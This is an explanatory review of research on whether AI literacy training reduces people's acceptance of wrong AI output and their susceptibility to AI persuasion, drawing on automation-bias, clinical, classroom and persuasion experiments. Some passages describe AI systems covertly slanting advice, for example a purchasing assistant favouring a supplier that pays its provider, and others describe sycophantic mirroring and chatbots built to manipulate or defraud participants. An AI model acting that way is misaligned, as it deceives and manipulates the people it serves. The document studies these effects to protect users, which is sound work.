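Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how much wrong AI output trained and untrained office staff accept in ordinary jobs some months after the training. The available evidence comes from flight and process-control research, schools, online studies and hospitals. It suggests that training can change how people use AI for at least a few days. There is much weaker evidence that training makes them better at telling right output from wrong.

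*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) is closer to workplace conditions than most studies. Its design copies a company roll-out, with a baseline test, a randomised self-directed programme of around three working days, and a second test of how well people perform their tasks. But task scores do not measure how often people accepted wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results across the experiments they reviewed, and several measures had no effect on appropriate reliance or made it worse. Those measures included changes to the interface as well as instruction.

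### Cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots, because pilots and plant operators were already supervising automated systems. They distinguish commission errors from omission errors. A pilot makes a commission error if she shuts down a healthy engine because the system wrongly reports a fire, and an omission error if she misses a real fire because the system gave no alarm. In an insurance office, sending a customer an exclusion that the software invented is a commission error, and paying a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it is an omission error.

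In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews, under different instructions. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors (following wrong directives) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation did not report). Crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did, which is discouraging for offices that rely on a colleague to check work.

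In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found nearly the reverse. Their 24 participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing faults, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others.

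People seem to learn to guard only against the particular failures they have been taught about or have experienced. That would explain both results, although the tasks differed and 24 people is a small sample. If so, a course on invented citations may do little to help a lawyer notice that her research tool has left out a decision that goes against her client.

A decade later, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that practice does not cure complacency, which means checking an automated system less than one should, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is fair if "prevent" means eliminate, but it is somewhat too bleak as a summary of Skitka and colleagues, whose training did reduce one type of error.

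### Short texts and videos

The text that Puppart and Aru gave to Estonian pupils did not significantly reduce overreliance, but two earlier texts seem to have done better. In 2021, Chiang and Yin reported that they significantly reduced overreliance with a short warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text meant to improve AI literacy reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

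The warning in Chiang and Yin's study was more useful than a general lesson about hallucination in one respect, because it specified when to be suspicious. A claims clerk can apply a similar rule by checking letters more carefully when the customer has an unusual policy. A general warning that chatbots sometimes invent things is less useful to her because it applies equally to every letter on her screen.

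Averages may also hide differences between people. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that AI literacy measures have succeeded only for people with certain characteristics. An employer that buys a course because of one positive study can't assume that its staff resemble the people who benefited.

A randomised trial on health questions, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, compared a short animation, a set of images and a control condition. People who saw the animation or the images became less willing to ask ChatGPT risky questions, such as what a test result means or which treatment to have, but remained about as willing as the control group to ask low-risk ones. They also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less. The animation had larger effects than the images.

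That pattern is encouraging, since a film that merely scared people would have put them off both kinds of question. But the trial measured what people intended to ask, not what they went on to ask. It also concerned the choice to consult a chatbot, which people can base on the question, whereas nothing marks a wrong answer as wrong when it arrives.

### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a French study in which pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. They learned how language models work and fail, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of these exercises resembled the later test.

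Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Three of the prompts contained the necessary details, and three left out something important, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely. The researchers did not tell the pupils about the difference.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
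|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discrimination between complete and incomplete prompts, d' | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often, which was the clearest effect. They also rejected more of the incomplete prompts without rejecting significantly more of the complete ones. They scored higher on telling the two kinds apart, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .150).

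Trained pupils were also better at replacing a prompt. When untrained pupils rejected a complete prompt and wrote their own, their answers scored about four points lower than when they accepted it. Trained pupils' scores didn't fall when they rewrote prompts. Suspicion can therefore do harm if people don't know how to improve on what they reject, as when the Estonian pupils rejected a wrong solution and then chose another wrong one.

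For an employer, the main limitation is that accepting a poor prompt is different from accepting a wrong answer. The closest measure to overreliance was whether pupils judged the chatbot's answers correctly. Trained pupils' judgements followed the quality of the prompt more closely. This suggests that they noticed more of the weak answers, but it does not show how often they accepted wrong ones.

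The comparison is also less secure than a randomised one because the school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop. Classes attended or missed it as a group, but the analysis treated each pupil as a separate case, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less interested than the others, their absence would make the trained group look better than it should.

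*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) suggests another benefit of teaching people to prompt. Sixty participants ranked items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training, in which some learned general prompting and the others learned how to avoid sycophancy. People who began with a poor ranking got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to mirror their reasoning. The sycophancy training improved the advice by reducing this mirroring, but users' mistakes still carried over into it.

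A clerk can easily apply this lesson by asking "Does this policy cover the leak?", which at least leaves the answer open, instead of "This leak isn't covered, is it?", which invites agreement. This kind of training reduces how much wrong advice users receive, so they benefit even if they get no better at spotting it. The results are preliminary, and better advice does not guarantee a better decision.

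### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Training might reduce overreliance by letting people find the AI's errors for themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this on 234 online participants, who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI system classified each review and highlighted the words it based the classification on. Participants first judged ten reviews, answering each one alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice.

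Most participants then practised on eight more reviews. They said whether the AI was right, corrected its highlighting, and immediately learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone finished with another ten reviews.

The practice did not help. Accuracy among those who took it fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before the practice and 30% after it. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% after. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its advice would have scored well above the average participant.

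He and colleagues suggest that people who saw the system's weaknesses early came to underrate it. The practice set may have encouraged this, because the AI was wrong in four of the eight cases, compared with two in ten during the test. Participants who saw the wrong advice first had the largest drop in justified switching, from 43% to 29%, but the order of the cases made no statistically significant difference. The trained groups also did not change significantly more than the control group. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

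Other research makes the explanation plausible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even when the system performed as well as expected. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a supervisory control task to vary how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures had particularly strong effects.

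This is a problem for the checking exercise that the imaginary German insurer might use. If three of the ten practice letters contain an invented exclusion, but the chatbot invents one in only 1 of every 20 letters at work, the clerks may think the chatbot is far less reliable than it is. The insurer could tell them the real error rate, add many more letters without errors, and put the errors where the chatbot usually makes them.

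### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The trial that people cite most readily against training involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave them 75 minutes to work through six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual resources whenever they wished. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

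Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1% of cases, against 90.5% with error-free advice). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, which was optional.

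The trial shows that these physicians were vulnerable to bad advice even after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, confirms that the course came before the trial, so only exposure to the errors was randomised. Untrained physicians might have lost more points than these physicians did, or fewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also concludes that the trial neither measures the effect of training nor proves it ineffective.

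The errors probably also misled physicians less than the 14-point difference suggests. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the other group had it on only three. A physician who spotted every error and ignored the chatbot's advice on the other three cases would still have had to manage them without its help, and would probably have scored lower.

A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough estimate of how much that help raises scores. In it, 58 trained physicians completed a similar set of cases. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. In the trial with planted errors, scores were 14 points lower across all six cases. If the three cases without errors were unaffected, scores on the three flawed ones were about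 28 points lower.

So the physicians may have done little worse than they would have without the chatbot. The comparison is crude, because the trials may have used different cases and some physicians never opened the advice. A third group working without AI would have shown whether the chatbot misled physicians or merely failed to help them. The distinction matters less for patients, since the diagnosis was wrong either way.

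According to the companion trial's abstract, the result underscores the need for AI education. That doesn't follow, because both groups in that trial were trained too. A comparison with another trial is more suggestive. Sánchez describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through six cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their median score only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

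Together, the two trials may suggest that training helps physicians use good advice, which would make it a remedy for underreliance. Goh and colleagues listed poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions among the possible reasons for their result. But the trials also differed in their physicians and in how well those physicians did without AI. The Pakistani group started from 42.6%, so it had far more room to improve.

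To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise both who is trained and who receives flawed advice, which makes four groups. They could then see whether flawed advice harms trained physicians' diagnoses less than those of untrained physicians. A later trial of a behavioural nudge, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited only physicians with AI training.

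Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot improved the rankings of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that the students did not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence.

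The ratings are weak evidence for that reading, since a student who changed her mind because of the chatbot was right to call it influential, whether or not it had helped her. The study also had no comparison group without the lecture. The chatbot helped more students than it harmed, but it still led about one in seven to a worse answer shortly after a lecture about its limits.

### Knowing the subject

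Professional experience offers clearer protection against overreliance than AI training has so far. Sánchez reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
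|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were correct. They differed clearly only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right. The system was simulated, its error rate was far above that of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The study therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in practice.

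*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, supports the same conclusion. The odds ratio for automation bias between more and less advanced trainees was 0.09, a very large difference, but the study had only 20 residents, so the true size could be quite different.

Neither study tested a course in AI literacy. People were protected by knowing enough about mammograms to form their own opinion. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI system and for others as coming from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. If people follow bad advice from human experts just as readily, ignorance of how AI works can't be the main reason they follow it from AI.

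For an insurer, this suggests spending part of any AI training budget on teaching policy wording. A clerk who knows the exclusions by heart will be surprised by one the AI has invented and have a reason to look it up. However, such experience takes years to build, and firms often give AI tools to junior staff to make up for the lack of it.

### Knowing about errors without noticing them

People can learn that chatbots invent things and still accept an invention, because nothing in the text reminds them of what they learned. For example, a made-up insurance exclusion looks like the real ones around it. To catch such errors, a clerk might have to stop and check forty times a day without any visible reason to do so.

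The more successful forms of training gave people something specific to look for: unfamiliar data in Chiang and Yin's study, a type of question in the health trial, and a prompt with missing details in the French workshop. The French researchers suggest that their workshop may have strengthened pupils' tendency to act on problems they noticed more than their ability to notice them. This would explain why trained pupils asked many more follow-up questions, although their discrimination scores barely differed from those of the other pupils.

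An employer can build on this by tying each check to an event that the clerk cannot miss. For example, it could replace "Be critical of AI output", which is not tied to any event, with "Whenever a letter refuses a claim, find the clause it cites". This covers the letters in which an invented clause does the most harm, but it would not catch an error in a letter that approves too large a payment.

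### The cost of checking

Some people doubt an AI suggestion but decide that the doubt isn't worth pursuing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a model in which people weigh the benefit of using an AI suggestion against the mental effort of doing without it. On this view, overreliance is often a reasonable way to save effort, though it sometimes turns out badly.

Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a letter against the policy, and one letter in 20 contains an invented term. A clerk who checks every letter spends an average of 200 minutes for each invented term she finds. Her manager sees the time this takes, but the customer who would have received the false letter doesn't know she stopped it.

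Training could change this calculation by persuading her that errors are more frequent or more harmful than she thought, but if her estimate was about right, this would mean misleading her. Teaching her a faster way to check is more promising. If she can find the relevant clause in two minutes, the checking time per invention falls to 40 minutes, even if her attitude to AI stays the same.

Some AI output is harder to check. Sánchez contrasts AI that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, where the radiologist only has to look, with a chatbot that proposes a diagnosis, where checking the answer takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review of AI in medicine, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez says this difference in how easily output can be checked may explain why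 AI has improved cancer screening in large trials while physicians with a chatbot have gained less than the chatbot's accuracy would suggest, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

This is a problem for literacy training because people often most want help with tasks where the output is hardest to check. An insurance clerk, for example, is more likely to ask a chatbot about a complicated claim than a simple one.

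### Rare errors

Even motivated people struggle to check a system's work when they almost never find errors. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of aviation research, reports that people cannot sustain effective attention for hours while watching for rare, unpredictable events. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours also come to underestimate the chance of failure, and their confidence, though well grounded, makes them slow to notice a failure when it happens.

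People can be more likely to miss a system's errors when it is more accurate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer errors than when they did the task by hand. The article also reports complacency among both experts and novices.

People can also become less attentive when an AI gives no warning. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases that the AI missed, they found a median of 71% of the cancers without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the set. Still, the readers made omission errors, the type that the training by Skitka and colleagues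 failed to reduce.

Trainers can warn people that their attention will drift, but a course can't provide the occasional errors that would keep them alert afterwards. The insurer could do so by continuing to mix its test letters into ordinary work. Bahner and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect this to work better than a warning, though only against the types of error the insurer plants.

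### How long the effect lasts

The French researchers tested their pupils after two days, and most studies test people within the same session, so it is unknown whether trained people still check AI output six months later. Under Article 4, however, employers are expected to support literacy that people will use for years.

Knowledge seems to last for some weeks. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* followed learners of English after they were taught to write with or without ChatGPT. On a 16-point AI literacy measure, the group with specially designed teaching gained 3.75 points and kept 3.48 of them four weeks later. A group that used ChatGPT in the standard way gained 1.78 points and kept 1.30.

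Those learners took the delayed test without AI, so it didn't measure whether they would have caught a chatbot's mistake. Knowledge and habits may also fade at different speeds. A clerk who has checked 300 letters and found no errors may still remember the course but have stopped checking.

Regular use of AI might also weaken the professional skill that protects people. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of cases in the three months before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the loss is real, a single training course at the start would become less adequate over time.

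### More confidence and more use

Training can also create more occasions for overreliance by leading more people to use AI. In a randomised trial, *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, the share of doctors in the intervention group who used ChatGPT rose from 6.3% before the training to 62% two weeks after it ended. Usage in the control group stayed around 4%. The trained doctors also rated ChatGPT as more helpful than they had before.

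Suppose six out of 100 doctors use ChatGPT, and each receives ten wrong recommendations a year and accepts four of them. Together they accept 24. If training raises the number of users to 62 and halves their overreliance rate, they accept 124. A study that measured only the rate would miss this increase.

These doctors mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, literature searches, translation and writing, where a mistake usually does less harm than in a diagnosis. They also received more good advice, and the overall effect may well have been positive. Employers who teach prompting and productivity in the same course as error-checking should expect the same rise in use, and should measure how many errors people accept as well as the rate at which they accept them.

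Training may raise users' confidence more than their skill. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports that 139 students rated their own AI literacy at 3.57 on average before a course and 4.23 after it, a large increase. One of the biggest gains was in their perceived ability to evaluate AI output. Fernandes and colleagues found that self-declared AI experts judged their own results less accurately, which is a reason to doubt that the students' ability improved as much as their ratings. Students who overestimate their ability to notice errors have less reason to look for them.

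## Whether training protects against manipulation

Overreliance leaves a mistake that somebody could find, but manipulation may not. Suppose a purchasing officer asks an AI assistant to compare five suppliers, and the assistant describes one first and at greatest length because that supplier pays the assistant's provider. She chooses that supplier. Every fact in the comparison is true, so she will find no error however carefully she checks the text.

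Users may not notice AI's influence on them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has shifted. A user can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about the questions the AI raised. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

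Knowing the subject may still help somewhat. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, slanted AI search answers strongly shifted people's attitudes towards ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected.

Because there are no wrong answers to count, researchers have to compare how far opinions or choices move under the same influence in groups with and without training. This can show that training protected the trained group as a whole, but usually not which individuals the influence moved.

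### Open persuasion, slant and fraud

In open persuasion, people can see that someone wants to change their mind, as when a charity's chatbot asks for a donation. Open persuasion can do good, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory, and is manipulation only if it deceives people or bypasses their judgement. With slant, a system appears neutral but steers people through the information it selects or how it words it, as in the supplier comparison. Fraud uses a lie to obtain money or information, as when a chatbot poses as the company's bank.

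Fraud is the easiest of these to teach people to resist, because refusing is always right. Argument is harder, because people may be right to accept an honest one, and a course that makes them refuse everything does some harm. Slant is harder still, because people have to suspect it before they can resist it.

Covert slant may also have less effect in everyday use than people fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For some voters, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

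The covert attempt failed partly because basic income never came up for 40% of the people in that group. This would not limit a purchasing assistant, because its users ask about suppliers every day. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

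### The LLMimic experiment

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether teaching AI literacy protects people against persuasion. The team built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, then imitate model answers, then choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Their score changes with each choice, and short explanations cover topics such as hallucination. The tutorial also gives examples of manipulation, demonstrates emotional appeals and personalisation, and has players produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

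The researchers analysed results from 274 American adults, 141 randomly assigned to the tutorial and 133 to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three GPT-4o chatbots, which adapted their replies to the person's age, education and other details. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without a specific cause. The third helped people choose one of five New York hotels and marked some as "Featured".

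These scenarios correspond fairly well to open persuasion, fraud and slant, although Fan and colleagues class the hotel recommendation as ethical. They counted as persuaded anyone who agreed to pay or chose the hotel that the chatbot was promoting.

| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Malicious request for money | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
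| Promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All scenarios | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

The tutorial reduced the share of people persuaded by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth. After adjustment for the scenario and people's backgrounds, it reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so they fell by a larger percentage than the share did.

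The evidence for any effect is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, which is consistent with anything from a very large effect to almost none. A simple comparison of the two totals gives a p-value of about .06. None of the three scenarios shows a significant effect on its own, though the groups were small and the effect is in the same direction in all three.

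### Resistance or better judgement?

The tutorial reduced donations to a legitimate charity by about as many percentage points as payments to the malicious chatbot. If accepting the charity's request and refusing the malicious one count as correct, the tutorial made people less willing to agree to either request but practically no better at telling them apart (d' was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial). The calculation is rough, because different people faced the two requests and declining to donate is not a mistake. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, including beneficial persuasion.

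The amounts paid are more encouraging. Among those who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 against $61). When people who gave nothing are included, the tutorial group's average was still higher for the charity (about $50 against $47) and lower for the malicious chatbot (about $11 against $20). But only 11 people in each group paid the malicious chatbot, and no real money was involved. The researchers had told participants this and asked them to act as if the money were real.

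Players did not report becoming better at recognising persuasion. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 5.53 on whether they realise when AI is influencing their everyday decisions, against 5.42 in the video group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their ratings of whether they can prevent such influence were also close to the video group's. The ratings and the persuasion task came soon after the tutorial, and the researchers did not test anyone again.

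### Whether literacy explains the effect

Fan and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to test how the tutorial worked. If literacy explains the effect, the tutorial should raise literacy, and people with higher literacy should be harder to persuade.

Training raised self-rated literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale with a maximum of 70 (standardised effect 0.27, p < .001), with the largest gain in people's confidence that they could explain how AI learns from data. But literacy did not predict persuasion (−0.04, p = .72). Multiplying the two effects gives the part of training's effect on persuasion that passes through literacy, about −0.01 out of a total of −0.14. Trust in AI did not explain the effect either, since it fell by similar amounts in both groups and did not predict who was persuaded.

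This result has at least three possible explanations. The questionnaire may be too crude to capture what people learned, since it asked them to rate themselves. The total effect may be partly due to chance, as its p-value in this analysis was .053. Or the tutorial may have worked as a warning, because players had just seen examples of AI manipulation while the video group had watched a history of AI. A comparison group that saw the same examples without the role-play would separate the effect of the warning from that of the lesson. Fan and colleagues also call for a more closely matched comparison.

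The third reading is probably the most useful to an employer, because a warning is much cheaper than a tutorial.

### Labels that name the author

The simplest form of disclosure is telling people that an AI wrote what they are reading. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

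The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about as much among people who saw the AI label as among those who saw no label, even though nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it. The difference was 0.11 points, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that the label reduced the messages' effect by more than about 1.7 points.

Earlier studies had produced mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But how persuasive people find an argument doesn't always match whether they resist it. In the LLMimic experiment, people who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more persuasive than those who hadn't, but chose its hotel less often.

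The label's failure is also less worrying than it looks. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in the messages, which relied on evidence and expert opinion. A reader who is convinced by a sound argument has no reason to change her mind on learning that a machine wrote it. She cannot learn from the label whether the author is trying to influence her or has left something out.

### Warnings about motive

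A warning that does mention motives seems to work much better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue selectively.

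The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no measurable further effect. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, and Orchinik and Rand infer that the warning protected people against political persuasion specifically.

That inference needs further testing, because every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade. A warning might reduce an honest adviser's influence just as much, even if people's answers to a general question about trust stayed the same. Orchinik and Rand say future work should examine the effect on beneficial persuasion.

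DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) give a reason for concern in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They selected 2,144 people who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then argued for the economists' position. Before the conversation, some participants read that the chatbot's training data favoured the party they opposed.

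The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%. Only 22% of people who saw it completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. A warning can therefore make people resist corrections as well as manipulation. Employers are unlikely to teach anything so partisan, but a course that describes AI systems as biased without explaining when or how could have a similar effect.

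The transcripts suggest that warnings work by leading people to argue with the chatbot rather than simply ignore it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more. People can only resist in this way when they see an argument they can answer.

### Slanted writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence its user's views while giving them little to argue against. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

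Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this work in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools in the first of two experiments. Autocomplete suggestions favouring the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

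The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in participants' views. Most people who saw biased suggestions described them as reasonable and balanced.

None of these studies gave the same warning to both kinds of user, so they can't show why warnings worked in conversation but failed with autocomplete. The researchers suspect that writing a biased sentence itself changes attitudes, perhaps because people infer their views from what they have written. If so, a warning about the source doesn't address the cause, because the words feel like the writer's own. An older experiment by Fogg and Nass, which Requarth describes, also shows that knowledge can do little to protect people. Players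 of a guessing game were told repeatedly that a computer's praise would have nothing to do with how well they played. After being praised, they still rated their performance higher than people who got neutral feedback.

For employers, writing assistants may be the more common case. A manager who drafts staff appraisals with autocomplete gets hundreds of small suggestions a week, and a warning in last year's course would have to be effective against each of them.

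### Teaching the techniques in advance

Another approach is to teach people what manipulation looks like before they meet it. This approach comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), he compared it to vaccination, because people who meet a weakened version of an argument and see it refuted should be better able to resist the full version later.

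Researchers at Cambridge later applied the idea to online misinformation through games and short videos, and called it "prebunking". In one field experiment, 90-second videos in YouTube's advertising slots showed about 5.4 million users weakened examples of techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. Teaching people to recognise such techniques is attractive to employers, because staff who recognise false urgency could apply the lesson to any supplier's chatbot.

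However, recognising a technique does not guarantee better judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but not at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. The emotional tone of a message does not show whether it is true.

Most of this evidence concerns fixed material such as headlines and posts. In a conversation, helpful and manipulative replies may alternate, and according to *AI Watchdog* it is unclear whether the skill carries over. A chatbot can also switch techniques when one fails. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that AI literacy courses should let people experience AI failures for themselves. This is plausible, but the argument rests on the older research.

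The timing of help may matter more than its content. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that was trying to shift their beliefs. They moved 15.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale without help, and 3.3 points when the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat. Because this safeguard is built into the interface, users have to understand a label when they need it, but they don't have to remember a lesson from a course and realise that it applies.

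### What phishing training achieves

For years, employers have trained staff against one kind of manipulation, phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned its 19,789 employees to five groups, and they received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in four groups saw some form of training when they clicked, and those in the fifth saw only an error page.

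Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant but small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 employees, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points means 17 fewer clicks. That helps somewhat if each click does separate damage, but very little if one stolen password is enough to get in, because more than 100 other people still click.

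The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues caution that people who choose to finish may differ from those who don't.

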